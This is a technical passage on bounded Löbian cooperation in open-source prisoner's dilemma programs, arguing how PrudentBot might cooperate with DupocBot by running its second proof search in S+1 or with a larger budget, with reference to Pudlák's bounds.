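Duclaux and colleagues write that with budgets "there is no stronger system to move to, only a larger budget". This is true in their library, where every search uses S and all programs in a match share one budget. A program could instead run its second search in S+1, which is S with the added axiom that S is consistent. The bounded Löb theorem then seems to restore cooperation with DupocBot, although the following argument is an inference that no proof assistant has checked:

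1. DupocBot(k) cooperates with DefectBot only if S proves within k symbols that DefectBot cooperates. S can also prove that it doesn't, so S would be inconsistent. S+1 therefore proves, for all k at once, that DupocBot(k) defects against DefectBot.
2. This proof has a fixed length. Applying it to a particular k adds only a constant times lg k symbols, so PrudentBot's second search succeeds at every large budget.
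3. S can verify that fixed proof, so S itself proves that the second search succeeds for all large k.
4. Only the first test remains. PrudentBot now cooperates exactly when it proves that DupocBot cooperates, and the argument for two DupocBots shows that both cooperate.

The same argument applies when this PrudentBot plays itself, because it too cooperates with DefectBot only if S proves that DefectBot cooperates. It still defects against CooperateBot, which fails the second test. It is still unexploitable, because unexploitability depends only on the first test and the soundness of S.

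The second search could stay in S if PrudentBot tested the implication "if S has no contradiction of length at most 2k, my opponent defects against DefectBot". The premise is true, so an opponent that passes still defects against DefectBot. For DupocBot(k), the implication has a short proof at large budgets, because a proof of at most k symbols that DefectBot cooperates would lead to a contradiction only slightly longer than k. The library's search statements can already contain implications, negations and bounded boxes, so this version probably needs no change to the proof system.

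Giving the second search a budget K much larger than the first search's budget k should also work. If DupocBot(k)'s search against DefectBot fails, S can prove this by checking every candidate proof. If that search succeeded, S would be inconsistent and would prove everything, including that the search fails. Either way, S has a proof that DupocBot defects against DefectBot, and S can show that this proof exists in one general argument, without assuming its own consistency. If K is large enough for that proof, DupocBot can therefore prove that PrudentBot's second search succeeds.

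A statement that writes out K in full might still not fit within DupocBot's budget, because checking every candidate takes exponentially many symbols, so K would have about k digits or more. The program would have to compute K from k with a short formula. Pudlák's polynomial upper bound suggests that a power of k, which has few digits, might be enough, but S would also have to prove that bound.

Neither change works against every opponent. A PrudentBot with second budget K faces the original problem when it plays DupocBot(K), because it needs a proof of at most K symbols that a search with budget K fails. If the opponent searches for proofs in S+1, a second search in S has to prove that S+1 has no contradiction of length up to about k. Pudlák conjectures that theories like PA have no polynomial-length proofs of such statements. If he is right, no second budget polynomial in k would be enough.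 Proving the conjecture would be very hard, because Pudlák notes that such lower bounds imply P ≠ NP when the theory is sufficiently weaker than the one whose consistency it has to prove.
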